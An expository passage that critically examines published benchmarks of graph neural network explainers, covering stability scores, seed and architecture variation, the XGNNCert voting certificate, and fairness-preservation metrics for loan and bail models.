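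Suppose a customer has eight links and the explainer marks two of them. After a small correction to the graph, it marks one of those links and one other. The masks differ on two of the eight entries, so the L1 distance is 2/8 = 0.25. Each mask marks two links and they share one, so the cosine similarity is 1/2 and the cosine distance is 0.5.

The two measures differ more when masks are small. If an explainer marks one link out of 40 and then marks a different one, the explanation has changed completely and the cosine distance is 1. The L1 distance is 2/40 = 0.05, so an explainer can get a good L1 score by marking very little. GraphXAI's score tends to rise with the number of altered copies a researcher tries, because it keeps the worst one.

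### GNNExplainer scores the same as chance

The table gives Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju's instability scores for six of their datasets. Lower scores are better. The first five methods select links and the last four select features.

| Method | German bank | Bail | Credit cards | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.378 |
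| GNNExplainer | 0.377 | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.192 | 0.376 |
| PGExplainer | 0.367 | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.372 | 0.367 | 0.381 |
| GraphMASK | 0.270 | 0.251 | 0.036 | 0.600 | 0.742 | 0.125 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.183 | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.224 | 0.142 | 0.270 |
| Random features | 0.386 | 0.403 | 0.426 | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.375 |
| Plain gradients | 0.222 | 0.285 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.359 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.226 | 0.140 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 0.372 |
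| GraphLIME | 0.096 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.052 | 0.440 | 0.374 |

The score 0.375 appears repeatedly because it is the expected score for two random masks. If two masks each keep a random 25% of the links, a given link is in the first but not the second with probability 0.25 × 0.75, and in the second but not the first with the same probability. The masks therefore differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 of their entries on average.

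GNNExplainer was within 0.002 of this value on the bank, bail, credit card and ogbn-arxiv data, and PGExplainer did hardly any better. If GNNExplainer marks ten of the applicant's 40 links, and the clerk's correction has the same effect as the noise in these tests, only two or three of the ten will be in her new explanation.

This calculation assumes that the normalised distance is the L1 distance divided by the number of entries. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju don't give the formula, but their scores for random features confirm it. The credit card data has 13 features, and a quarter of them, rounded up, is four. Two random selections of four differ on average in 2 × 4/13 × 9/13 = 0.426 of the entries, which is the reported score. The same calculation gives 0.401 for the bail data, which has 18 features, and 0.384 for the German bank data, which has 27. Both are within 0.002 of the reported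 scores.

Chance is therefore a little different for features and links. On the credit card data, chance for features is 0.426. Plain gradients beat it with a score of 0.333, not far below GNNExplainer's 0.375.

Some of the scores for research papers can't come from masks of a fixed size. Two masks that each keep a quarter of the features can differ on at most half of their entries, yet Integrated Gradients scored 0.894 on Cora. Tied importance scores may be the cause. A paper's features in Cora record which of 1,433 words it contains, so most are zero. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each of these features an importance of exactly zero. If the cut-off falls among the ties, the mask may keep almost every feature. Noise breaks many of the ties in the altered copy, so its mask may keep only a small share. Random features scored 0.181, which suggests that this share was 10%,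 since two random masks that each keep 10% of the features would differ on about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 of their entries. A mask that keeps everything and one that keeps a tenth would differ on 90% of their entries, which is close to the 0.894 for Integrated Gradients.

These odd scores affect the study's conclusion that gradient-based methods have poor stability. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.501 over the eight node-classification datasets, but only 0.272 without Cora, PubMed and Citeseer. Plain gradients averaged 0.243 over all eight, close to GraphLIME's 0.232, even though GraphLIME belongs to the surrogate-based family that the study ranks first on stability.

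### When a stable explanation is no better

An explainer that returned the same mask for every customer would have an instability of 0 by either formula, lower than GraphMASK's 0.036 on the credit card data, even if the mask had nothing to do with the GNN. GraphMASK came close to this on ogbn-arxiv, where it had the lowest instability of the nine methods but also the highest unfaithfulness.

A faithful explanation also has to change sometimes. Suppose the GNN refuses the applicant because of her low savings. The bank then corrects two entries in her file, raising her recorded savings and adding a late payment, and the GNN refuses her again, this time because of the late payment. The prediction is the same but the reason has changed, so a good explainer should return a different mask. Under the 2022 definition, that change in the mask counts as instability, because the definition only requires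 the predicted class to stay the same. GraphXAI's extra condition on the GNN's output or internal numbers excludes many such cases.

The size of the changes matters for the same reason. The 2022 definition requires "infinitesimally small" changes, but the noise used in the experiments, described earlier, was much larger. For a paper in Cora, it alters about 143 of the 1,433 entries that record the paper's words. Some of the measured instability may therefore come from explainers that correctly followed a change in the GNN's reasoning.

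Small changes are even harder to define for molecules, because adding or moving a single bond can produce a molecule that can't exist. Agarwal and colleagues left molecules out of GraphXAI's stability results for this reason.

### Why the studies disagree about PGExplainer

PGExplainer's average instability in the 2022 study was 0.375, worse than every other method except Integrated Gradients. But in GraphXAI its explanations were the most stable, with instability 35.35% below the average of the other explainers. The table shows GraphXAI's scores on SG-Base for the GIN model. A dash means the explainer doesn't produce that kind of mask.

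| Explainer | Nodes | Links | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.920 | 1.167 | 0.997 |
| Plain gradients | 0.806 | – | 0.925 |
| GradCAM | 0.263 | – | – |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.432 | – | 0.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.727 | – | 0.917 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.431 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.984 | – | – |
| PGExplainer | 0.217 | 1.000 | – |
| SubgraphX | 0.745 | 0.815 | – |

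PGExplainer was the most stable method for nodes, but the least stable of the three explainers for links. The 2022 study scored PGExplainer's link masks, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the type of mask. PGExplainer scores links directly, and averaging link scores into node scores can hide changes. If the scores of Ben's two links swapped after a small correction, the link mask would reverse, but Ben's score would stay the same because it is the average of the two.

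GNNExplainer shows the same pattern, with 0.431 for nodes and 0.995 for links. An auditor who needs to know which customers influenced a decision may therefore get a fairly stable answer from a method even if the links in its explanations change almost completely.

The link scores in GraphXAI also have problems. Cosine distance can't exceed 1 unless some entries are negative, so the random masks that scored 1.167 can't have consisted of zeros and ones. PGExplainer's link score is exactly 1.000 with a standard error of 0.000, which would mean that for every node, at least one altered copy's mask had no overlap with the original mask. An error such as an empty mask seems more likely, because some software reports a cosine distance of 1 when one of the masks is empty.

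PGMExplainer had the lowest average instability in the 2022 study (0.211) but the highest for nodes in GraphXAI, where it did worse than random nodes. If it marks only a few parts of the graph, the L1 distance would understate its instability, but the cosine distance wouldn't. The two studies also use different graphs and GNNs, and neither compares the two distances on the same masks.

### A different seed or a different GNN

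An explanation can change even if the graph doesn't. Many explainers start from random numbers, set by a seed, and adjust them step by step, so two runs may end up with different masks for the same prediction. *GnnX-Bench* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) measures this variation separately from the effects of changing the graph or the GNN. Its stability score is the Jaccard index of the links in two explanations, so higher is better.

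For the seed test, Kosan and colleagues ran each explainer three times on the same trained GNN and compared the top ten links. For the architecture test, they compared explanations for a GCN with those for three other types of GNN (GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE). The table averages each set of three comparisons, with the seed result before the slash and the architecture result after it. RCExplainer, which performed best overall in the benchmark, trains a model to select links whose removal would change the prediction. Kosan and colleagues don't report a random baseline for these tests, so the "chance" column is an estimate based on each dataset's average number of links.

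| Dataset | Links per graph | Chance | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (molecules) | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.82 |
| MUTAG (the smaller collection) | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.59 |
| Mutagenicity (the larger one) | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.51 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.39 | 0.79 / 0.51 |
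| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.88 / 0.40 |
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.30 |

GNNExplainer was the least stable across seeds on every dataset except MUTAG. Its score of 0.18 on IMDB-B means two runs shared about three of their ten links. That is clearly above chance, unlike its results on the bank's data. The scores on AIDS are high partly because any two selections of ten links from 16 must overlap.

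Changing the type of GNN altered GNNExplainer's explanations hardly more than changing the seed did. On Proteins, both scores were 0.28. If the bank replaced its GNN and got different explanations from GNNExplainer, it couldn't tell whether the new GNN used different links or the explainer had started from different random numbers. With RCExplainer, the score on Proteins was 0.88 across seeds but only 0.40 across architectures, so most of the change there seems to come from the GNN. Kosan and colleagues count disagreement between architectures as instability, but different GNNs may well use different links, in which case their explanations should differ.

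The explanations from different seeds preserved the GNN's prediction about equally well. Kosan and colleagues conclude that many explanations of similar quality exist and that no single one is complete. This fits the earlier suspicion that the links in a bank's graph may be interchangeable. If they are, the seed can determine which ten the explainer marks.

The seed test keeps the GNN fixed, so it doesn't show how much explanations would change if the bank retrained the same type of GNN on the same data. That matters because banks update their models.

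Kosan and colleagues also tested the methods on graphs with randomly added links. PGExplainer and RCExplainer, which learn from many graphs and apply what they learn to new ones, were more stable than GNNExplainer, which learns from scratch on every graph. All methods did worse on IMDB-B, which has many more links to choose from.

The benchmark's results for counterfactual explainers need more caution. These methods look for the smallest change to a graph that alters the prediction. RCExplainer can also be used this way, and its results for different seeds had a Jaccard index of 0.99 or more on IMDB-B. But this score compares the whole graphs that remain after the change, and RCExplainer removes only one link. If two runs each remove a different link from a graph with 97 links, their explanations have nothing in common, but the remaining graphs share 95 of the 97 links and score 0.98.

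### What the theorems say about stability

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju also prove upper bounds on instability for one explainer from each family. Like their bound on unfaithfulness, these bounds guarantee stability only if they are small, and they can't show that an explanation is unstable.

Theorem 2 covers plain gradients:

‖∇f(x_u′) − ∇f(x_u)‖ ≤ γ₃ × ‖x_u′ − x_u‖.

The left side is the change in the applicant's gradient, and the right side contains the size of the change to her features that caused it. The proof again uses a GNN with one message-passing layer and softplus. The slope of softplus is the sigmoid function, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, so a small change in the features can't make the gradient jump.

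γ₃ is a product of four factors. One is the gap between the GNN's probabilities and the correct answer, and another is the strength of the classifier's weights. The weights of the message-passing layer count twice, because they affect both the input to the sigmoid and the gradient on its way back to the features. Suppose the layer can stretch a distance by 1.5, the classifier can stretch it by 2, and the GNN gives the correct class a probability of 90%. The gap is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, so γ₃ is 0.14 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.64. If the features change by 0.1, the gradient changes by at most 0.064.

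This guarantee doesn't cover the GNNs in the study's node-classification experiments, which used ReLU instead of softplus. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, so an arbitrarily small correction to the applicant's file can add a new term to the gradient. The changes measured on the German credit graph stayed below the bounds, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

Even with softplus, stable gradients don't guarantee stable masks. If savings score 0.0501 and loan length scores 0.0499 at the 25% cut-off, a change of just over 0.0002 in one score can swap them in the explanation. A GNN that is nearly certain of a correct answer has a very small γ₃, but its gradients are also very small, so their order may still change easily.

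Theorem 3 covers GraphMASK, which uses a small trained network to decide whether the GNN needs the message along a link:

‖z_u′v − z_uv‖ ≤ γ₄ × ‖q_u′v − q_uv‖.

Here q contains the GNN's internal numbers for the two linked customers and z is the link's score. The scoring network multiplies q by a table of weights, normalises the result, applies softplus and multiplies by more weights. If these steps stretch distances by factors of at most 1.5, 2, 1 and 1, γ₄ is their product, 3. A change of 0.05 in the internal numbers then moves the score by at most 0.15. The theorem applies to one GNN layer at a time, and it doesn't limit how much q changes when someone corrects the applicant's file. The proof treats the mean and standard deviation in the normalisation step as fixed after training, although layer normalisation usually recalculates them for every input.

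The argument depends on the scoring network being the same before and after the change. GNNExplainer has no such network because it searches for a new mask each time, so this kind of proof can't apply to it. This difference may also help explain why explainers that learn from many graphs did better when Kosan and colleagues added links.

Theorem 4 covers GraphLIME, the surrogate method that compares how similar customers are on each feature with how similar their predictions are. Noise in a feature multiplies each similarity by some factor, and the theorem collects these factors in a table W. GraphLIME's feature weights depend on the inverse of the similarity table, so the theorem bounds their change by

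γ₂ × tr((1/(eᵀW⁻¹e))⁻¹ − I),

where e is a list of ones, I is the identity matrix, tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table, and γ₂ doesn't depend on the noise.

The formula fails in a case with only two customers. If the noise multiplies their similarity by a, the bound becomes γ₂ × 2(1 − a)/(1 + a). When the noise makes them less alike, with a = 0.9, the bound is about 0.11 × γ₂. When it makes them more alike, with a = 1.1, the bound is about −0.10 × γ₂. A distance can't be negative, so this bound can't hold if γ₂ is positive. The error arises because the proof needs W to be positive definite, which requires checking every possible list of numbers, but it checks only a list of ones. The theorem also leaves out the penalty that pushes most of GraphLIME's weights to zero, even though that penalty helps determine which features appear in the explanation.

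### A guarantee from majority voting

A few deliberately chosen edits can do more harm than random noise, changing an explanation drastically without changing the prediction. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* that two earlier defences, including RCExplainer, did not withstand such edits. They propose XGNNCert, which adds a voting procedure to an existing GNN and explainer and guarantees that part of the explanation will remain after any small set of edits to the links.

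Suppose the GNN has to classify a molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds. XGNNCert works as follows:

1. It assigns every possible pair of atoms to one of, say, 20 groups. A hash function, which turns the atoms' numbers into a fixed but random-looking value, determines the group. The pair 12 and 21 always gets the same group, whether or not a bond connects these atoms.
2. It builds 20 new graphs, one for each group. Each contains the molecule's real bonds from its own group, plus all possible pairs from some of the other groups, including pairs with no bond between them.
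3. The GNN classifies all 20 graphs, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.
4. The explainer scores the links in every graph that agrees with this prediction. A link gets a vote each time it is among the top scorers, and the real bonds with the most votes form the explanation.

Step 2 includes the extra pairs because spreading 31 bonds over 20 graphs would leave only one or two in each, too few for an explainer to work with. Li and colleagues usually got the best results when each graph included 20% to 40% of the groups in full.

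The guarantee holds because each edit affects only one of the 20 graphs. Adding or deleting a bond changes the graph for that bond's group. Every other graph contains either all pairs from that group or none of them, so it stays the same. Three edits can therefore change at most three graphs.

If the votes from 20 graphs are 15 for "mutagenic" and five for "not mutagenic", the lead is ten votes. Each edit can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead by two, so four edits can't change the prediction. The same reasoning applies to the explanation. If one bond has 12 votes and another has five, three edits can reduce the lead of seven by at most six, so the first bond still ranks higher.

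A certificate from XGNNCert guarantees that if someone changes no more than M links, the prediction will stay the same and so will at least λ of the links in the explanation. A lower λ allows a higher M. The threat model assumes that the attacker won't delete links in the explanation itself, because people would notice.

Li and colleagues report that, on artificial graphs with planted house-shaped subgraphs, XGNNCert guarantees that the explanation contains at least two of the five ground-truth links when an attacker changes 6.2 links on average. The other three could still disappear, so an explanation can meet this guarantee and look mostly different. The guarantee may be of limited use to a chemist who needs the whole fragment.

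XGNNCert also takes more computation. With 20 groups, the GNN runs 20 times and the explainer up to 20 times. The graphs are also denser, because 30 atoms form 435 possible pairs, and including 30% of the groups adds about 130 pairs to each graph. Most of these pairs aren't real bonds, so the GNN has to classify graphs that look nothing like molecules. Li and colleagues report that explanations stay as accurate as before when nobody has tampered with the graph. The German bank's 1,000 customers would form 499,500 possible pairs, compared with 22,242 actual links, though using only the applicant's neighbourhood would reduce the number of pairs. Li and colleagues designed the method mainly for classifying whole graphs and discuss individual nodes only as an extension.

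The voting procedure also introduces a new instability. Its groups depend on how the atoms are numbered, so renumbering the atoms of the same molecule can change the votes, and therefore the prediction or explanation. An ordinary GNN gives the same prediction whatever the numbering. The certificate covers only added and deleted links, so it wouldn't apply to the clerk's correction of the loan amount.

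## Do explanations show whether the model is biased?

An auditor who suspects a bank of discriminating against women who apply for loans can test the GNN it uses by switching an applicant's recorded gender from female to male, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the GNN and the explainer again. If the GNN does not use gender, neither the prediction nor the explanation should change. If it penalises women, the auditor should be able to see that in its explanations.

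Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju measure this property, fairness preservation, with two scores, one for a single person and one for two groups.

### Two mismatch scores

The score for a single person is the distance between two masks:

counterfactual fairness mismatch = D(E_u, E_uˢ).

E_u is the applicant's mask and E_uˢ is the mask for the same applicant with the sensitive attribute flipped. D is the distance each study uses to measure instability, so a score of 0.05 in the 2022 study means that 5% of the mask's entries changed when the attribute flipped.

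The group score compares two statistical parity gaps. A statistical parity gap is the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. One gap comes from the GNN's ordinary predictions and the other from its predictions on the masked graph:

group fairness mismatch = |gap from the full graph − gap from the explanation alone|.

Suppose a bank's GNN approves 80% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 0.30. When it is given only the parts of the input that the explanations keep, it approves 60% of men and 55% of women, a gap of 0.05. The mismatch is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The explanations leave out most of the bias, so an auditor who relied on them would conclude that the bank treats men and women almost equally.

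The absolute values can hide a much worse error. If the GNN, given only the explanations, approved 50% of men and 80% of women, that gap would also be 0.30 and the mismatch would be 0, a perfect score. Yet the explanations would suggest that the bank discriminates against men. Without absolute values, the two gaps (men's rate minus women's) would be +0.30 and −0.30, which differ by 0.60.

The 2022 definition can also miss indirect bias. It takes one applicant, makes slightly altered copies of her, and compares the copies recorded as men with those recorded as women, instead of comparing real men and women. The copies are mostly alike in other respects, so the gap mainly captures the direct effect of the recorded gender. Suppose the GNN ignores gender but refuses people with low incomes, and the bank's female applicants earn less than its male applicants. The GNN would approve fewer women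 overall, but the gap among any one applicant's copies would be close to zero.

The gap among copies may also be noisy. The experiments changed each feature of a copy with a probability of 10%. If a copy's gender changes only in this way, about five of 50 copies belong to the other group, and changing the prediction for one of those five moves the gap by 0.20. Such chance differences don't cancel out when the study averages over customers, because each mismatch is already an absolute value. It is also unclear how the study assigned copies to groups, since adding normally distributed noise to a gender coded as 0 or 1 gives a number such as 0.6.

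### Results for gender, race and age

The sensitive attribute is gender for the German bank's customers, race for the defendants on bail, and age for the credit card holders. The table gives both scores for each dataset, and lower scores are better by the study's definition. As before, the first five methods select links and the last four select features.

| Method | Counterfactual: bank | Bail | Credit cards | Group: bank | Bail | Credit cards |
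|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.359 | 0.364 | 0.366 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| PGExplainer | 0.360 | 0.355 | 0.348 | 0.079 | 0.064 | 0.022 |
| GraphMASK | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.185 | 0.223 | 0.154 | 0.129 | 0.130 | 0.161 |
| Random features | 0.387 | 0.403 | 0.424 | 0.165 | 0.144 | 0.045 |
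| Plain gradients | 0.137 | 0.173 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.210 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.053 |
| GraphLIME | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.018 |

GraphMASK's explanations hardly changed when the sensitive attribute flipped, with a score of 0.004. Credit card holders have about 96 links each on average, so this score means about 0.4 changed entries per person. Swapping one marked link for another changes two entries, so GraphMASK made roughly one swap for every five people. GNNExplainer scored 0.366, so it replaced almost as many links as a fresh random selection would, which scores 0.376 (close to the chance value of 0.375 for instability).

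Random links had a better group score than every explainer on the bail data. GraphMASK clearly beat random links only on the credit card data. It also scored better on the bank data (0.046 against 0.061 for random links), but the standard errors are 0.006 and 0.009, so the difference could be due to chance.

A low group mismatch is hard to interpret because the tables give only the difference between the two gaps, not the gaps themselves. If the GNN's own gap for credit card holders averaged 0.010, an explanation that removed the bias entirely would also score 0.010.

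### Why link masks preserve the group gap

Random links had a much lower group mismatch than random features on all three datasets, probably because of how the study applies masks. A link mask removes some of the applicant's links but keeps all her features, including her gender. If the GNN penalises women directly, it can still do so on the masked graph, so the gap remains. A feature mask that leaves out gender sets it to zero for every copy, so the gap due to gender disappears.

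An explanation can therefore preserve the gap without revealing it. Group mismatch measures whether a bias remains in the masked graph, but a person reading the explanation sees only the mask. For example, GraphMASK might mark ten other customers as the reason for a refusal and get a group mismatch near zero, even though nothing in the explanation would suggest gender to an auditor.

This weakens the study's conclusion that perturbation-based explainers best preserve group fairness. The study tested three of them, GraphMASK, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, all of which select links. Their average group mismatch over the three datasets was 0.046, slightly worse than the 0.041 for random links.

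### When the explanation ought to move

The study's formal definition of counterfactual fairness preservation doesn't say that less movement is better. It requires

D(E_u, E_uˢ) ∝ f(G_u) − f(G_uˢ),

so the distance between the masks should be proportional to the change in the GNN's prediction. (The right-hand side needs an absolute value, since a distance can't be negative.) If flipping the applicant's gender leaves her probability of "bad risk" at 90%, her explanation should stay the same. If it lowers the probability to 40%, her explanation should change a lot.

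The experiments measure only the left-hand side and treat low values as good. But GraphMASK's 0.004 is good only if the GNN hardly uses age; otherwise, GraphMASK's explanations fail to show that the GNN relies on it. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju could have settled this by reporting how much the predictions changed when the attribute was flipped, which requires only running the GNN twice.

Even the proportional rule can fail an explanation that correctly identifies the bias. Suppose a model computes a risk score by adding 2 points for every late payment and 3 points if the applicant is a woman. The derivative is 2 for late payments and 3 for gender, so an explainer that keeps the feature with the largest derivative marks gender. If an auditor changes the applicant from a woman to a man, the score falls by 3 points and the applicant may get the loan. The derivatives stay the same, so the explainer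 marks gender again. The mask is right both times, but it fails the proportional rule because it didn't change when the prediction did.

For feature masks, a more direct test would be to find the people whose predictions change when their gender is flipped, and count how often their explanations include gender. Link masks have no entry for gender, so the best available clue is how much the mask changes when gender is flipped. This is a poor clue if the explainer gives different answers every time it runs.

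The table suggests that several explainers' scores depend little on how much the input changes. The instability test adds noise to about a tenth of a person's features and may rewire some links, while the counterfactual test alters a single feature. An explainer that responds to its input should usually score differently on the two tests, and some do. On the bank data, GraphMASK scored 0.270 for instability and 0.006 for counterfactual mismatch. Plain gradients scored 0.333 and 0.171 on the credit card data. But PGMExplainer scored 0.183 and 0.185 on the bank data, 0.226 and 0.223 on the bail data, and 0.156 and 0.154 on the credit card data. For GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the two scores never differed by more than 0.018.

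Most of the change in these three methods' explanations therefore probably comes from their own random numbers rather than the applicant's gender. A simple control would be to run the explainer twice on the unchanged file and measure how much the mask changes. If a third of GNNExplainer's mask entries change between those runs, a change of a third after a gender flip is not evidence of bias. The study doesn't report such a control.

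Flipping one person's attribute can also miss bias that comes through her neighbours. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) point out in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that people in a network are often linked to others like themselves. A GNN can then infer a person's gender or race from her neighbours, even if it isn't given that feature. This is a realistic concern for the bail and credit card graphs, which connect people partly by demographic similarity. Suppose the GNN refuses the applicant because most of her neighbours are women. Changing only her own gender would leave the prediction and the explanation the same, so the counterfactual mismatch would be 0 despite the bias.

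### Artificial graphs with a protected feature

Real data doesn't show whether a GNN should use a sensitive attribute, so Agarwal and colleagues used GraphXAI's generator, ShapeGGen, to build two otherwise similar graphs. In SG-Base, which they call weakly unfair, the protected feature carries no information about a node's label. In SG-Unfair, which is strongly unfair, the feature has the opposite value to the label 75% of the time. A good explainer should have a high counterfactual mismatch on SG-Unfair and a low one on SG-Base, where flipping the irrelevant feature should change nothing.

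The table gives the scores for SG-Base with the GIN model. A dash means the explainer doesn't produce that kind of mask.

| Explainer | Counterfactual: nodes | Links | Features | Group: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.763 | 0.997 | 0.810 | 0.023 |
| Plain gradients | 0.159 | – | 0.259 | 0.039 |
| GradCAM | 0.010 | – | – | 0.020 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.067 | – | 0.275 | 0.021 |
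| Integrated Gradients | 0.110 | – | 0.119 | 0.021 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.233 | 0.957 | 0.826 | 0.027 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.791 | – | – | 0.096 |
| PGExplainer | 0.009 | 1.000 | – | 0.029 |
| SubgraphX | 0.241 | 0.290 | – | 0.035 |

GradCAM and PGExplainer did well for nodes, while PGMExplainer's explanations changed more than a baseline of randomly chosen nodes. As on instability, PGExplainer had the best score for nodes and the worst possible score, exactly 1.000, for links. The link score again looks more like an artefact of empty masks than a response to the protected feature.

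On the group scores, the explainers barely differ from chance. Random nodes scored 0.023, where lower is better. Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM were better by 0.002 or 0.003, about the size of the standard errors, and the other five did worse. With the GCN model, Integrated Gradients was clearly better than random nodes (0.011 against 0.027), but SubgraphX was far worse (0.114).

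For SG-Unfair, Agarwal and colleagues show the counterfactual results only as a bar chart without printed values. According to their main text, most explainers had low scores, meaning that their explanations changed little when the protected feature was flipped and so failed to reveal the unfairness. But the chart's caption describes the explanations as sensitive to the flip. The main text is probably the better guide because it gives the reasoning behind its interpretation, but a finding this important needs published numbers.

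The main text names PGMExplainer as the best method on SG-Unfair because its explanations changed the most. But they also changed by 0.791 on SG-Base, where they should have stayed the same. An explainer that returned random nodes would appear equally sensitive to unfairness. A useful score would be the difference between the amount of change on the two graphs, since explanations that respond to the protected feature should change much more on SG-Unfair than on SG-Base, while random ones should not.

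It is also doubtful that the GNN trained on SG-Unfair was biased. ShapeGGen derives the protected feature from the label, so using the feature would not improve the predictions of a GNN that had already learned to recognise the planted shapes.

Using the protected feature as a shortcut would improve accuracy by only eight percentage points over always guessing the larger class. Two-thirds of the nodes belong to that class, so a model that always guessed it would be right 67% of the time. A model that guessed the opposite of the protected feature would be right 75% of the time. The GNN can also draw on the shapes and four informative features, so it may have used the protected feature a lot or hardly at all.

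The explainers that returned the same mask before and after the flip were right if the GNN didn't use the feature. Agarwal and colleagues count them as failures without reporting whether the flip changed any predictions. Their broader conclusion, that current explainers can't preserve the fairness properties of GNNs, may still be true, but the experiment on SG-Unfair doesn't establish it.

### Four bounds on the mismatches

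Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju prove three upper bounds on counterfactual fairness mismatch by adapting their bounds on instability. Theorem 5 covers plain gradients:

‖∇f(x_uˢ) − ∇f(x_u)‖ ≤ γ₃.

Theorem 2, the instability version of this bound, multiplied γ₃ by the size of the change to the applicant's features. Flipping a gender coded as 0 or 1 changes the features by exactly 1, so the bound here equals γ₃. With the earlier value of 0.64, flipping the gender could change the gradient by up to 0.64.

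This shortcut works only for a fair model. The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that the GNN gives the applicant and her altered copy the same probabilities, which is reasonable after a tiny correction. But a biased GNN gives different probabilities after a gender flip. Suppose the probability of the correct class falls from 90% to 40%. The distance between the GNN's probabilities and the correct answer then rises from 0.14 to 0.85. The gradient is proportional to this distance, so with the weights from the earlier example, its size can go from 0.42 to 2.55. This change of about 2.1 is more than three times the supposed maximum.

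(All the derivatives can grow by the same factor in this case, so their order, and with it the mask, may not change at all. A bound on the gradients therefore isn't a good guide to the mismatch between masks, whichever way it errs.)

Theorem 6 covers GraphMASK:

‖z_uˢv − z_uv‖ ≤ γ₄ × ‖q_uˢv − q_uv‖.

As in Theorem 3, q contains the GNN's internal numbers for two linked customers and z is the score of their link. In the first layer, q consists of the customers' features, so the flip changes q by 1 and the bound is γ₄. With the earlier value of γ₄ = 3, a link's score could change by up to 3. That is a loose guarantee for a method whose masks consist of zeros and ones, but GraphMASK's mismatches were tiny in practice.

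Theorem 7 applies the GraphLIME formula from Theorem 4 to a flipped attribute. The proof of Theorem 4 assumes that the noise in a feature is so small that its square can be treated as zero. Flipping an attribute from 0 to 1 changes it by 1, which is still 1 when squared, so that step isn't valid for a flip.

Suppose two customers are both women, so their similarity on gender is 1. If the auditor changes one of them to a man, the similarity falls to about 0.61 under GraphLIME's bell-shaped similarity function with a width of 1. The formula omits the squared term, so it leaves the similarity at 1 and gives a bound of zero. That would mean GraphLIME's weight for gender can't change, although the similarities used to calculate that weight have changed considerably.

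Theorem 8 concerns group fairness and applies to any explainer:

group fairness mismatch ≤ Σ_s |Err_s(masked − full)|.

The sum runs over the two groups, and Err_s measures how much the predictions for group s change when the GNN gets only what the explanation keeps. In the earlier example, the approval rate for men fell from 80% to 60%, so at least 20% of the men got a different decision. The rate for women rose from 50% to 55%, so at least 5% of the women got a different decision. These minimum shares add up to 0.25, which equals the mismatch.

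The published proof derives two upper limits for the same quantity and wrongly sets them equal. A number can have two different upper limits (3 is below both 5 and 7). The conclusion still holds because a simpler argument proves it. A gap between two approval rates can't change by more than the two rates change in total, and a rate can't change by more than the share of people whose decision changes.

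On the German credit data, all the measured mismatches stayed below their bounds, but this check can't fix the proofs and covers only one dataset. For counterfactual fairness, it covers only the three explainers that have their own theorems.

### Do the four properties come in pairs?

Theorem 8 implies that an explanation that keeps almost every decision the same must have a small group mismatch, but a small group mismatch doesn't imply that almost every decision stays the same. If 10% of men went from approval to refusal and another 10% went from refusal to approval, the men's approval rate would stay the same. The explanation would be wrong for a fifth of the men and could still have a group mismatch of zero.

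Unfaithfulness and group fairness mismatch were closely related, with a correlation of 0.87 across 27 averages (nine methods on three datasets). The relationship also holds within the bank dataset, where the nine methods rank in the same order on both scores except that two neighbouring pairs swap places. An auditor who already knows how faithful an explainer is will usually learn little more from its group fairness mismatch.

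The correlation of 0.85 between instability and counterfactual fairness mismatch is less convincing. It also rests on 27 averages, and 12 of these come from four methods (two random baselines, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer). All 12 are high on both scores, because a mask that changes on every run will differ a lot whether the researcher adds noise or flips an attribute. Without these four methods, the correlation across the remaining 15 averages falls to about 0.35. On the bank data, for example, GraphMASK was the least stable of the five remaining methods but had by far the lowest counterfactual mismatch.

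So a stable explainer doesn't necessarily have a low counterfactual mismatch, and an unstable one may still ignore the sensitive attribute. The published correlation is strong mostly because some explainers are close to random.

### Are the explanations equally good for everyone?

An explainer could preserve a model's fairness perfectly and still give some people less faithful explanations than others. Suppose 70% of the bank's customers are men, and the explainer's unfaithfulness is 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women. The average over all customers is about 0.05, which looks acceptable, but a woman who asks why the bank refused her is much more likely than a man to get a misleading explanation. Neither fairness mismatch is designed to detect this, and the 2022 study's tables average each score over all the test nodes.

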